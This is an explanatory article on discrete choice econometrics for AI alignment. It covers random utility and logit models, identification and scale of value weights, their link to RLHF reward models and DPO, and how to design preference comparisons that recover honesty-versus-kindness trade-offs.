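# Recovering value weights from choices: discrete choice econometrics for AI alignment

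## How a choice can reveal the weight given to a value

Discrete choice analysis is the part of econometrics that deals with choices from a finite set of options, such as a commuter's choice between car and train or a shopper's choice among brands of coffee. Its practitioners infer from these choices how much each feature of the options mattered to people. Daniel McFadden, who developed much of its theory and method in the 1970s, shared the 2000 Nobel memorial prize in economics for the work. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, now face the same problem. They have large collections of choices between pairs of AI outputs and want to know what values those choices express.

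Suppose a user shows a chatbot a first attempt at a short story and asks for an opinion. On some agreed rating scale, candidate reply A is 2 points more honest than candidate reply B, and B is 3 points kinder than A. A labeler, a person who compares model outputs to produce training or evaluation data, picks one. A labeler who picks A gives up 3 points of kindness to get 2 points of honesty, which is weak evidence about how that person weighs the two, because a single pick is compatible with a huge range of weights. Narrowing that range takes many picks and a model that connects weights to picks.

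The model starts from attributes. An attribute is a measured feature of an option, here honesty and kindness in points. Each attribute has a value weight, the coefficient that says how much one more point of it adds to the option's utility, and utility is a single number for how good the option is by the chooser's lights. Write h for the weight on honesty and k for the weight on kindness. The utility of a reply is then a weighted sum:

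V = h × honesty + k × kindness

Reply A scores 2 points higher on honesty and 3 points lower on kindness, so its utility advantage is d = 2h − 3k. With weights h = 0.6 and k = 0.3, d = 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3.

The same labeler may answer the same question differently on two occasions, and two labelers with similar values may choose different replies. A weighted sum alone can't account for this variation, because if labelers always took the reply with the higher V, someone with these weights would choose A every time.

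### Adding a random part

The random utility model splits the utility of reply A into two parts, U(A) = V(A) + e(A), where V(A) is the systematic part, the weighted sum above, and e(A) is a random part that the analyst does not observe. Reply B's utility is split the same way, with its own random part e(B). The labeler picks the reply with the higher total, so they choose A when V(A) + e(A) is greater than V(B) + e(B), or equivalently when e(B) − e(A) is less than d. The probability of choosing A is therefore the probability that this difference is less than d.

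To turn that into a number, the analyst has to assume a distribution for the draws. The usual assumption is that they are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the chance of a draw below x is exp(−exp(−x)). The rest is a short calculation. Hold e(A) at some value x; A then wins with probability exp(−exp(−(x + d))). Average this over every possible x, using the Gumbel density exp(−x) × exp(−exp(−x)). Substituting t = exp(−x) turns the average into the integral of exp(−t(1 + exp(−d))) for t from zero to infinity, and the result is the logit formula:

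P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

In the example, d is 0.3, exp(−0.3) is about 0.741, and 1/1.741 gives a 57.4% chance of choosing A. The labeler leans towards the honest reply but would still pick the kind one about 43 times in 100. If the weights were swapped, so that honesty counted 0.3 and kindness 0.6, d would fall to −1.2 and the chance of choosing A to 23.1%. The weights can be inferred from choices because different weights produce different percentages.

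With more than two options, the same assumptions give option i a probability of exp(V(i)) divided by the sum of exp(V(j)) over all options. This formula imposes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), meaning the odds between two options stay the same when a third is added or removed.

### What the random part stands for

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone published the first model of this type in 1927, as a theory of how people judge which of two stimuli is stronger. R. Duncan Luce, another psychologist, arrived at the ratio formula in 1959, and around the same time the economist Jacob Marschak brought Thurstone's approach into economics. McFadden wrote in ACCESS Magazine that he had drawn on all three to devise something practical for empirical work. Other researchers had by then used logit models for some years, but his 1974 paper was the first to derive the model from a population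 of people who each maximize their own utility.

The psychologists and the economists wrote down much the same equations but interpreted them differently. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000) explains that, on the psychological reading, a person's choice is itself probabilistic. McFadden treated each person's choice as fully determined and attributed the randomness to what the analyst does not know. Train's standard textbook, *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, agrees with McFadden that observed and unobserved factors together determine the choice, and that probability enters only because the researcher cannot observe all of them.

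For the two replies, the unseen factors might include features that nobody rated, such as B being shorter or A opening with a cliché. The labeler might also have been tired and clicked without reading to the end, or might have read both replies carefully and been torn. The formula can also be derived without hidden random draws. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) describe a chooser who randomizes on purpose, maximizing expected reward minus a penalty for departing from some default pattern of choice. The penalty can represent limited capacity to process information. With one common measure of that penalty, and an even split between A and B as the default, the result is again the logit formula.

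The formula can't distinguish these explanations. A share of 57.4% could come from one labeler who wavers, one who is decided but sometimes careless, or a group in which a firm majority wants A and a firm minority wants B. An AI developer would want to respond differently in each case. Better data collection would address carelessness, but if labelers care about an unrated feature, the analysis has left out one of their values.

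A model with a wrong weight in it can still predict a total very well, so anyone who wants the weights themselves needs a stricter standard than predictive success. McFadden's best-known test of his method is an example. In the early 1970s, while the San Francisco area was building the BART rail system, he used a survey of individual travelers to forecast its use. The official forecast gave BART about 15% of all work trips. McFadden's team forecast 6.3%, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. But he conceded in ACCESS Magazine that the team was partly "right for the wrong reasons", because it had overestimated both how willing people were to walk to a station and how many would keep taking the bus.

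### What it means for a weight to be identified

A parameter is identified if, given the model, only one value of it is consistent with everything that unlimited data of the available kind would show. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) surveys the many senses in which econometricians use the word "identification" and traces them to this one idea. Estimation means getting close to the parameter's value with the data one has. Lewbel puts identification logically first because no estimator can reliably approach the value of a parameter that even unlimited data would leave undetermined.

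Even unlimited choices between replies A and B would not determine the weights h and k. The analyst would know the 57.4% exactly and could invert the logit formula to recover d = ln(0.574/0.426) ≈ 0.3. The analyst would then know only that 2h − 3k = 0.3. This equation holds if h = 0.6 and k = 0.3, if h = 0.9 and k = 0.5, or if h = 0.15 and k = 0, which would mean that the labeler doesn't care about kindness at all.

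Replies C and D form a second pair. They are equally kind, but C is one point more honest. If labelers choose C 64.6% of the time, the log odds are 0.6, so h = 0.6, and the first equation then gives k = 0.3. The second pair therefore identifies both weights, which more labels on the first pair could not have done.

The other problem, estimation error, shrinks as the sample grows. With 100 choices between A and B, the 95% confidence interval around 57.4% runs from about 48% to 67%, which puts d between −0.1 and 0.7. With 10,000 choices, the range for d narrows to roughly 0.26 to 0.34. An analyst who mistakes a failure of identification for a shortage of data will spend money on more labels that don't resolve it.

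Lewbel also stresses that identification always requires a model, even in a pure experiment. The weights calculated above depend partly on the Gumbel assumption. Koyejo points out in *Human Preference Models*, a set of Stanford course slides on choice models for machine learning, that an analyst can use a normal distribution instead, which gives the probit model. If the difference between the two random parts follows a standard normal distribution, the same two percentages imply weights of about 0.37 and 0.19 instead of 0.6 and 0.3. Honesty still counts about twice as much as kindness, and this trade-off ratio is what choices can identify.

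### The same formula in RLHF

AI developers fit a model of this form when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for turning a raw language model into an assistant. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe three stages. Developers first train the language model to imitate good answers written by people. They then show labelers pairs of the model's responses and use the labelers' preferences to train a reward model, a second network that assigns a score, r, to any response to a prompt. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the version produced in the first stage.

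The reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. The chance that a labeler prefers response A to response B is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

With V in place of r, this is the logit formula for two options. Koyejo's slides equate "utility" in choice models with "reward" in reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies the formula as a binary logit model and reward model training as maximum likelihood estimation, the usual way to fit such a model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) places standard reward modeling within random utility models and matches its S-shaped curve to Gumbel noise.

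*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early paper in which people compared short clips of an AI agent's behavior, already shows the connection. It cites both Bradley and Terry and the choice rule of Luce and Roger Shepard. It also compares its approach to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other. On the Elo scale, A's lead of 0.3 is about 52 points, a slight advantage.

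That work also shows how a choice model's assumptions can fail in practice. Train requires the options in a choice to be mutually exclusive and to cover every possibility. In the 2017 setup, people could also declare two clips equally good or impossible to compare. The researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and dropped the incomparable pairs. This is a reasonable way to train an agent, but it is a loss for anyone trying to recover value weights, because the pairs that people find impossible to compare may be the ones where their values conflict most.

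A larger difference between a reward model and a set of value weights is that the reward model's weights are not attached to named values. In the simplest version that Liu and colleagues set out, the reward is a weighted sum of features, and fitting it amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between two responses' features. But the features are the language model's internal representation of the text, a list of 768 numbers in the smallest version of GPT-2 and 12,288 in GPT-3. Each number gets a weight, but none is labeled honesty or kindness. In practice, developers usually train the whole network together, so the reward is no longer a weighted sum of fixed features. A trained reward model can therefore predict that labelers will prefer response A without showing how much of that preference is due to honesty. To estimate that, an analyst has to measure named attributes of each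 response and fit the logit model to those measurements.

Researchers can use this method to estimate the value weights of human labelers. The labelers' choices determine the scores, and the last stage of RLHF trains the language model to give responses that score well. If labelers as a group give up a lot of honesty for a little kindness, the finished assistant is likely to do the same, and it would be useful to know this before training starts. The estimate is harder to interpret when labelers disagree, because a single set of weights blends their different priorities.

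The other use applies the method to the AI model itself. A language model also chooses among things it could say, and an analyst can fit weights to its choices in the same way, without assuming any experience or intention behind them. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this with a problem close to the one about the short story. The researchers told language models how many stars, from one to five, a speaker would privately give someone's cake or poem, and asked which of eight phrases the speaker would be most likely to say. They then fitted a softmax choice model, the many-option form of the logit, to the answers. Its weights cover being informative, making the listener feel good, and managing how the speaker comes across. The task and the choice model came from an earlier experiment with people, so human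 estimates were available for comparison.

Among the early-2025 commercial models the researchers tested, the versions that reason before answering put more weight on information relative to the listener's feelings. Instructions to be informative or to be kind moved the weights in the expected direction, and further than the same instructions had moved people's. The fitted weights also predicted answers that had been held back from the fitting, with an average squared error of 0.03, against 0.06 for weights drawn at random. So the weights capture something stable in how the models answer, although random weights are easy to beat. McFadden's experience with BART suggests that even a much better prediction would not prove that each weight is right.

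## Why choices reveal ratios of weights and not their size

The same choice percentages gave an honesty weight of 0.6 under the logit model and 0.37 under probit. Most of that gap arises because, by convention, the standard logit model fixes the standard deviation of the difference between the two random parts at about 1.8, while the standard probit model fixes it at 1, and the fitted weights scale with it. Nobody observes utility directly, so the analyst must choose a zero point and a unit for it, and neither choice affects which reply a labeler picks.

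### The zero point and the unit

Adding 5 to the utilities of both reply A and reply B leaves the difference d at 0.3, so the labeler still chooses A 57.4% of the time. A utility or reward score therefore has no meaning on its own. Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, draws a comparison with temperature, where warming from 1°C to 11°C is an increase of 1,000% in Celsius, 53% in Fahrenheit and 3.6% in Kelvin. A claim that one chatbot's average reward is 50% higher than another's is arbitrary in the same way.

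Adding the same constant to every option's value may still change what people choose, though. *Generalized Multivariate Extreme Value Models for Explicit Route Choice Sets* (2018) describes a traveler choosing between routes costing 1 and 6, and then between routes costing 100 and 105. The logit model predicts the same choice probabilities in both cases, which is hard to believe. A labeler might likewise care more about a 2-point gap in honesty when one of the replies is a lie than when both are nearly perfect. In that case the weighted sum is the wrong formula for V, and changing the zero point won't fix it.

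The unit is the more troublesome convention. Write the random part as s × e, where e is the standard Gumbel draw and s sets its spread. The logit formula becomes

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/s))

If h, k and s all double, d doubles too and d/s stays the same. The scale is 1/s, the size of the systematic part of utility relative to the random part, and the analyst estimates each weight multiplied by the scale. Software sets the scale to 1, but Hess and Rose point out in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that this is only another way of saying that choices identify the product of weight and scale. More elaborate models have the same limitation. *Nested logit* (2026) describes a model that sorts similar options into groups, each with its own scale. The analyst still has to fix exactly one scale, however many levels of grouping there are.

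Noise can have a large effect on choices even when values stay the same. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates labelers of varying noisiness and notes that doubling the spread of the noise has the same effect as halving every difference in reward. If labelers got a pair right 90% of the time, doubling the spread lowers that to 75%.

### Three labelers

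Suppose Ruth, Omar and Jill each judge many pairs of replies, and the analyst fits a logit model to each person's choices, setting the scale to 1. In one pair, replies C and D are equally kind, but C is one point more honest.

| Labeler | Honesty weight | Kindness weight | Trade-off ratio | Chooses A over B | Chooses C over D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 57.4% | 64.6% |
| Omar | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2 | 64.6% | 76.9% |
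| Jill | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 | 23.1% | 76.9% |

Omar's estimated weights are double Ruth's. He may care twice as much about both values, or he may care as much as she does but choose with half the random spread, perhaps because he reads the replies more carefully. More choices of this kind would not show which explanation is right.

Ruth shares Omar's priorities, although her honesty coefficient is half of his. Jill has the same honesty coefficient as Omar, and the two behave identically on C against D, but when honesty and kindness conflict, Omar usually takes the honest reply and Jill usually takes the kind one. An analyst who compared only the honesty coefficients would miss this and conclude that Omar and Jill value honesty equally and that Ruth values it half as much.

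The same mistake is easy to make when comparing two versions of a language model, or one version on two kinds of prompt. If the honesty coefficient rises from one version to the next, the newer model may trade honesty against kindness exactly as before but answer more consistently. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, can also move every coefficient at once.

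### Ratios and a unit of account

Dividing one weight by another cancels the spread s, so the simplest remedy is to report the trade-off ratio. Gao's analysis of binary choice finds that coefficient ratios and choice probabilities don't depend on the normalization, while utility levels and percentage changes in utility do. *Personal preference or system role?* (2026), a study of British electric car users, examined both whether people would want battery swapping for themselves and what role they expected it to play nationally. The two sets of coefficients were on different scales, so the study compared ratios of coefficients within each set.

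Jill's ratio is lower than Omar's, but their choices don't show whether she cares less about honesty or more about kindness. Also, when the weight in the denominator is close to zero, a small change in it can change the ratio enormously. A labeler with weights of 0.6 and 0.01 has a ratio of 60, and one with weights of 0.6 and −0.01 has a ratio of −60, although they would choose almost identically. Gao shows that dividing by a single coefficient distorts the space of possible weights in this way, and that rescaling all the weights so that their squares sum to 1 does not. With this rescaling, Ruth's and Omar's weights both become 0.89 and 0.45.

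A more readable version of the ratio uses one attribute as a numeraire, the unit in which the analyst expresses everything else. With kindness in that role, utility becomes

V = k × (w × honesty + kindness), where w = h/k

The quantity in brackets is measured in points of kindness. For Ruth and Omar, w is 2, so A's advantage over B is 2 × 2 − 3 = 1, and they treat A as if it were one point kinder than B. For Jill, w is 1, so A's advantage is 1 × 2 − 3 = −1.

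When the numeraire is money, economists call this form willingness-to-pay space. If users chose between chatbots with different subscription prices, w would be the number of dollars a month they would pay for one more point of honesty. Hess (2026), in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*, proves that this form only rewrites the ordinary model as long as the weights do not vary at random across people, although applied papers often present it as a rival model that fits better or worse. Two specifications with the same random part are the same model if one more unit of each attribute changes utility by the same amount in both. For each pair (h, k) with nonzero k, exactly one pair (w, k) meets this condition. Maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed choices most probable, therefore fits both forms equally well and gives w = h/k. Hess credits Daly and colleagues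 with this result for fixed weights and extends the argument to models with varying weights, where the two forms can differ.

He also points out that the analyst still estimates the cost coefficient in willingness-to-pay space. The coefficient is outside the bracket, but authors often write that it is constrained to 1 because a 1 stands in front of cost inside the bracket. An analyst may instead fix that coefficient and estimate the scale, which is again the same model. The rewritten form is harder to estimate, however. The ordinary form has a likelihood surface with a single peak, whereas the rewritten form has flat spots where the numeraire's weight is zero, and a search that starts with the wrong sign may fail to find the maximum.

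Expressing weights in money makes results easy to read but can mislead about values. In one of Hess's examples, higher income makes people less sensitive to cost, which raises their willingness to pay for every other attribute by the same proportion. A rich user would then pay more for honesty than a poor user with the same honesty weight, because a dollar matters less to the rich user.

### The units of the attributes

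Weights expressed as ratios or in units of a numeraire still depend on how the analyst coded the attributes. If the raters had scored kindness on a finer scale, with ten new points for each old one, Ruth's kindness weight would fall from 0.3 to 0.03 per point and her ratio of honesty to kindness would rise from 2 to 20, though neither she nor the replies had changed. "Honesty counts twice as much as kindness" is true of Ruth only for the original two rating scales. To be usable, a report would have to define a point, for instance by stating that one step from "misleading" to "mostly accurate" makes up for two steps from "warm" to "neutral".

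Machine learning analysts routinely rescale their inputs before fitting. Erickson (2020), in *Identification of inferential parameters in the covariate-normalized linear conditional logit model*, shows that this is harmless for prediction but changes the coefficients, and derives formulas for recovering the original ones. If analysts divide each attribute by its standard deviation to put honesty and kindness on an equal footing, the resulting weights depend on the sample of replies as well as on Ruth's values. When honesty ratings in a collection of replies have a standard deviation of 1 and kindness ratings one of 2, Ruth's weights become 0.6 and 0.6, so honesty and kindness seem to count equally. In another collection, where both standard deviations are 1, honesty again counts twice as much as kindness.

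### Comparing groups

Sociologists met the scale problem when comparing men's and women's promotions. Allison (1999), in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, studied biochemists' promotion from assistant to associate professor. In his estimates, reproduced in Williams (2012), *Comparing Logit & Probit Coefficients*, each published article had a coefficient of 0.0737 for men and 0.0340 for women. The difference was statistically significant and suggested that a woman's article counted less than half as much as a man's. Allison pointed out that logit coefficients also reflect residual variation, the part of the outcome that the measured variables don't explain. If women's careers vary more for unmeasured reasons, all their coefficients will be smaller even if articles matter just as much. When he added a parameter for the difference in residual variation, he estimated men's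 residual spread to be 26% below women's, and the difference in the article coefficient was no longer significant.

That adjustment requires assuming that at least one of the underlying weights is the same in both groups. How we interpret the fitted weights for Omar and Jill depends on which underlying weight we assume they share. If they give honesty the same weight, their scales are equal and Jill cares twice as much about kindness as Omar does. If they give kindness the same weight, Jill's scale is twice Omar's and she cares half as much about honesty as he does. Both interpretations fit every choice they make equally well.

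*Modelling Heterogeneity* (Tutz, 2019) shows that the relative spread is not identified with one explanatory variable, but is identified with several if the analyst assumes that some weight is the same across the groups. Tutz suggests finding such a weight by testing which differences between the groups are insignificant. That test is not evidence about the underlying weights, however. Omar and Jill have identical honesty coefficients, but their honesty weights could still differ if their scales differ too.

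In 1993, Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published a more modest test, which checks whether a single factor can account for all the differences. Suppose a developer hires labelers through two firms and wants to know whether their values differ. The analyst fits the model to each firm's labelers separately, then pools the choices and fits one set of weights plus the scale of one group relative to the other. The test statistic is twice the drop in log-likelihood from pooling, where log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed choices. The analyst compares this statistic with a chi-squared distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are weights. If the drop is small, the two sets of weights are plausibly proportional, and a further test can fix the relative scale at 1 to see whether the groups differ in consistency. Groups of people like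 Ruth and Omar would pass the proportionality test with a relative scale of 2, while groups like Omar and Jill would fail it, given enough data.

Passing a test for equal weights is weak evidence that two groups share the same values when one group chooses nearly at random. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, simulated two groups of 5,000 people choosing among options with four attributes. One group valued all four, and the other, noisier group placed no value on two of them. Assuming equal weights and equal scale fitted badly (p = 0.0001), but equal weights with a relative scale of 0.32 fitted almost perfectly (p = 0.9995), so an analyst would have wrongly concluded that the groups had the same values. In a real survey about a marine conservation program, the researchers put 68 of the 318 respondents in a separate group because their answers looked random. The test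 still did not reject equal weights (p = 0.08), and the estimated relative scale was about 0.00000002. A scale that close to zero can make any set of weights fit a group with no discernible preferences. Davis and colleagues recommend reporting the relative scale and the rescaled weights for every group, so that readers can see when this has happened.

Tutz discusses an argument by Kuha and Mills that the problem mostly disappears if researchers care about the observed outcome and not about a hypothetical utility behind it. This holds for predicting how often labelers will choose A, because the choice probabilities are the same whatever the unit, but the problem remains for someone who wants to know what the labelers value. In the case of the biochemists, Tutz adds that a promotion committee might form clearer opinions of male candidates than of female ones. The difference in scale would then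 be part of how the committee treats women, and adjusting for it would remove information that matters to a reader concerned about fairness.

### Noise that varies by prompt

Labelers will probably agree more about which of two answers to an arithmetic problem is better than about two comments on a poem. The usual Bradley-Terry formula ignores this and gives every prompt the same noise. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a heteroskedastic version, meaning one in which the spread of the random part differs from case to case:

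P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)) / q))

Binary choices identify only the reward gap divided by q, the noise for that prompt. If the rewards for one prompt and its q all triple, the choice probabilities do not change. A reward model with no constraints on its scores across prompts therefore cannot distinguish a small gap under low noise from a large gap under high noise.

Named attributes help if the analyst assumes that the weights are the same everywhere. Suppose another prompt produces a pair with the same rating gaps as A and B, and labelers choose the more honest reply 64.6% of the time. The log odds are 0.6 instead of 0.3, so under that assumption there is half as much noise. But the choices would be the same if the noise were unchanged and labelers cared twice as much about both honesty and kindness on that prompt.

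Khorasani and colleagues try to recover the missing unit from judgments of strength. Some datasets record whether the labeler found a response slightly or much better, and the researchers turn each grade into a margin, the lead in reward that the preferred response should have. Each comparison then has a score, (reward gap − margin) / q. They prove that the scores determine q if and only if the margins cannot be written as differences between numbers assigned to the individual responses. Suppose the margin is 1 for response X over Y and 1 for Y over Z. If the margin for X over Z is 2, assigning 2, 1 and 0 to the responses reproduces all three margins, so the scores do not determine q. If that margin is 1, no such numbers exist, and adding the first two scores and subtracting the third cancels the rewards and leaves −1/q.

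A single comparison cannot satisfy this condition, and most prompts in the researchers' training data have only one. The theorem also assumes the scores are known, but strength labels alone do not provide them. The researchers therefore fit one function that predicts noise from features of the prompt, and they say it may pick up other kinds of error. In a version that also adjusts for response length, the method beat a matched standard method 68% of the time on one set of test prompts. This gain is useful for training, but it does not prove that the fitted q measures labelers' noise.

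### When scale itself matters

Ratios of weights are enough to describe one person's priorities, but not to settle a disagreement in favor of whoever minds more. Between A and B, Jill's fitted utility gap is 1.2 in favor of B and Omar's is 0.6 in favor of A. Her preference is twice as strong as his only if their random spreads are equal. If Jill's spread is half of Omar's because she reads more carefully, their preferences are equally strong. Converting both gaps to dollars would remove the scale, but a dollar matters more to some people than to others, so the strengths still couldn't be compared directly.

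Scale also matters in the last stage of RLHF, which trains the model to maximize the reward minus λ times a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With the usual penalty, KL divergence, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of A against B by exp((r(A) − r(B))/λ). Suppose the starting model produces A and B equally often and λ is 0.1. With rewards fitted to Ruth's choices, the gap r(A) − r(B) is 0.3, so the odds become exp(3), or about 20 to 1. The trained model then gives the honest reply 95% of the time, although Ruth chose it only 57% of the time. With rewards fitted to Omar's choices, the gap is 0.6 and the model gives that reply 99.8% of the time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* warns that this step can magnify errors in the learned reward that looked minor when developers fitted it.

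Only the reward gap divided by λ matters, so doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving the penalty. Some developers divide rewards by their standard deviation before training, and *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this amounts to changing the strength of the penalty.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that skips the reward model and trains directly on the labelers' choices, merges the two quantities into one setting, β. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) shows that β equals λ divided by the spread of the labelers' noise. Developers usually treat β as controlling only the penalty, which is correct only if their assumption about the noise is right. β also multiplies the size of each training update. In Kruzhilov's experiments with a small Qwen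 model, lowering β from 0.01 to 0.002 let the model move further from its starting point, as the usual interpretation predicts, but at much lower values the updates were so small that the model hardly moved. This was hard to detect from the training loss, which depends only on β multiplied by the model's preference margin. Runs with nearly identical loss curves ended up at very different distances from the starting model.

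## Designing choices from which weights can be recovered

Answers about replies A and B could not separate the weight on honesty from the weight on kindness, however many were collected, but adding a second pair, C and D, did. An analyst who writes or selects the replies can therefore decide in advance which weights the answers will reveal. Economists call a study designed this way a discrete choice experiment. The analyst picks the attributes, sets their units and levels, builds the pairs, decides how many answers to collect, and randomizes the order and wording that each person sees.

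### Attributes, levels and scores

*A Step-by-Step Guide to Design, Implement, and Analyze a Discrete Choice Experiment* (Pérez-Troncoso, 2020) recommends starting with a long list of attributes from earlier studies and experts, then merging some and discarding others. About 70% of published experiments use three to seven attributes. If the analyst leaves out an attribute people care about, its effect ends up in the random part of utility, but each extra attribute makes the task more confusing and every answer less informative. In the guide's example, a medicine has five attributes with two or three levels each. This allows 108 different medicines and 5,778 pairs, so the analyst has to choose which pairs to show.

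Each level of an attribute should be something a writer can produce and a reader can recognize. For the comments on the short story, the levels of honesty might be hiding the main flaw, hinting at it, and naming it.

People or a language model must then score each reply. Human scorers should not be the labelers who choose between the replies, because a labeler who likes a reply may rate it as more honest for that reason. A language model is cheaper, but the choices can influence its scores too. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) describes giving GPT-4o both responses and the annotator's choice, and asking which features had probably led to that choice. Scores produced this way may fit the choices only because the model saw the choices first.

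The alternative is to build the attribute into the text. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers to be longer, more flattering or heavier on jargon. Rewriting can change other things too, so they had the model rewrite each result again to reverse the change, then compared the two rewritten versions, which both contain the side effects the model's rewriting tends to introduce. The two versions can still differ in unintended ways. In one of their examples, the lengthened answer about exercise also mentions jogging, cycling and 30 minutes a day, so it contains more advice as well as more words. Independent raters should check that a rewrite changed only what it was meant to change.

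### Differences that vary independently

Only the attribute differences between two replies affect the choice, so these differences have to vary independently across pairs (the rank condition). In a matrix with one row for each pair and one column for each attribute difference, no column can be a weighted sum of the others if the choices are to identify all the weights.

Suppose the writer makes replies kinder only by cutting criticism, and each extra point of honesty always costs one point of kindness. A pair that differs by x points of honesty then differs by −x points of kindness, and the utility gap is

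d = hx − kx = (h − k)x

The choices identify only h − k, the difference between the weights on honesty and kindness. Weights of 0.6 and 0.3 fit exactly as well as 0.9 and 0.6, although the first ratio is 2 and the second is 1.5. To estimate the two weights separately, the analyst needs some replies in which more honesty doesn't come with less kindness, such as one that is harsh without being more honest, or one that points out the flaw warmly.

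When the differences between options on two attributes are strongly correlated, the analyst needs more answers to estimate their weights precisely. With only two attributes and a correlation of r between their differences, having to estimate the second weight leaves roughly a fraction 1 − r² of the information about the first. At a correlation of −0.9 this is 19%, so the analyst needs about five times as many answers as with uncorrelated differences to reach the same precision.

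Buchanan and Foster (2026) faced this problem in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, which measures how language models trade investment returns against risk. They dropped pairs in which one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. In every remaining pair, the portfolio with the higher return also had the higher risk, so the differences in return and risk tended to grow together. They therefore used an algorithm that counteracts this correlation to pick 680 pairs from thousands of candidates. An analyst who keeps only the pairs where honesty and kindness conflict should also choose among them in a way that counteracts the correlation.

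### Pairs near indifference

The standard measure of how much an answer helps is Fisher information, which determines how precise an estimate can be in a large sample. For a single weight, as Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, set it out for reward models, one answer contributes

x² × p(1 − p)

where x is the attribute difference and p is the chance of choosing the first reply. The term p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25 when people split evenly. It is 0.245 at p = 0.57 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99, so the lopsided pair needs about 25 times as many answers to measure its utility gap equally well. To put a 95% interval of ±0.1 around the gap takes about 1,570 answers in the first case and 38,800 in the second. Shen and colleagues compare the lopsided case to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player.

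The x² term grows with the differences between replies, but large differences usually make the outcome lopsided. When values conflict, the replies can differ greatly and the choice can still be close. If one reply is 4 points more honest and the other is 8 points kinder, Ruth is equally likely to choose either, because her honesty weight is twice her kindness weight.

When two replies differ only in honesty, no other attribute can offset the difference, and the most informative pair is one where Ruth clearly prefers one reply. Estimating her honesty weight to within ±0.1 takes about 1,680 answers on replies C and D, which differ by 1 point, but only about 315 on a pair that differs by 4 points, even though she picks the more honest reply in that pair 92% of the time. Beyond about 4 points, p(1 − p) shrinks faster than x² grows, so each answer gives less information about the weight.

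With several weights, the information forms a matrix, and a D-optimal design maximizes its determinant. This makes the joint confidence region for the weights as small as possible and excludes designs that fail the rank condition, since their determinant is zero. In tests on two datasets and three language models, Shen and colleagues found that two selection rules based on D-optimality gave accurate and stable reward models. The review *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* reports D-optimal designs in 13 of the 25 choice experiments whose method was reported.

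A design can include too many pairs that leave the chooser indifferent. If Ruth were indifferent between the options in every pair, each pair would satisfy hx + ky = 0, where x and y are the honesty and kindness differences. Every row of the matrix would then be a multiple of the same row, and the rank condition would fail. Her 50–50 answers would also be indistinguishable from coin tosses. A good design places pairs on both sides of indifference and includes some with a clear favorite.

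### A pilot and a second wave

To find pairs near indifference, the designer needs to know p, which depends on the weights the study is meant to estimate. Suppose the designer guesses that honesty and kindness count equally, and pairs a reply that is 4 points more honest with one that is 4 points kinder. Omar, whose weights are 1.2 for honesty and 0.6 for kindness, picks the more honest reply 92% of the time, so p(1 − p) is 0.076 instead of the expected 0.25.

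The usual solution is to run the study twice. Pérez-Troncoso builds the first design as if all the weights were zero, shows it to a small group, and uses the estimates to build a better one. *Evaluating Electric Micro-Mobility Related Mode Choice Stated Preferences* (2025) describes a pilot of this kind with 145 respondents. A pilot with Omar would suggest a ratio near 2, and the second wave could then set 4 points of honesty against 6, 8 or 10 of kindness. Shen and colleagues apply the same idea to reward modeling, refitting the model after each batch of labels and using the new estimates to choose the next.

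A design tuned to the pilot can still reveal little about some people's weights. Jill weighs honesty and kindness equally, and she would pick the honest reply less than 1% of the time in a pair that sets 4 points of honesty against 8 of kindness. *Simulated Annealing for Model-Robust Partial Profile Choice Designs in Healthcare Preference Studies* (2026) describes a Bayesian design, which averages the information over a range of plausible weights instead of relying on one guess. If the range includes ratios of 1 and 2, the design will contain pairs that are informative about Jill as well as Omar.

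### When one value always wins

Some agents favor the same value in every choice they are offered. Suppose a labeler or a language model always picks the more honest reply, even when it is only one point more honest and 10 points less kind. Let h be the weight on honesty and k the weight on kindness. If k is positive, these choices imply that the trade-off ratio h/k is above 10, but it could be 11 or 1,000.

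Statisticians call this perfect prediction, or separation, and it makes the usual estimation method fail. If a set of weights favors the chosen reply in every pair, doubling those weights makes every observed choice more probable. This remains true however many times they are doubled, so no finite weights maximize the likelihood. Software may report an arbitrary large estimate with an enormous standard error. After 20 honest choices out of 20 on the 10-point pair, the analyst can say with 95% confidence that the chance of an honest choice is above 86%, which puts h − 10k above about 1.8 but gives no upper limit.

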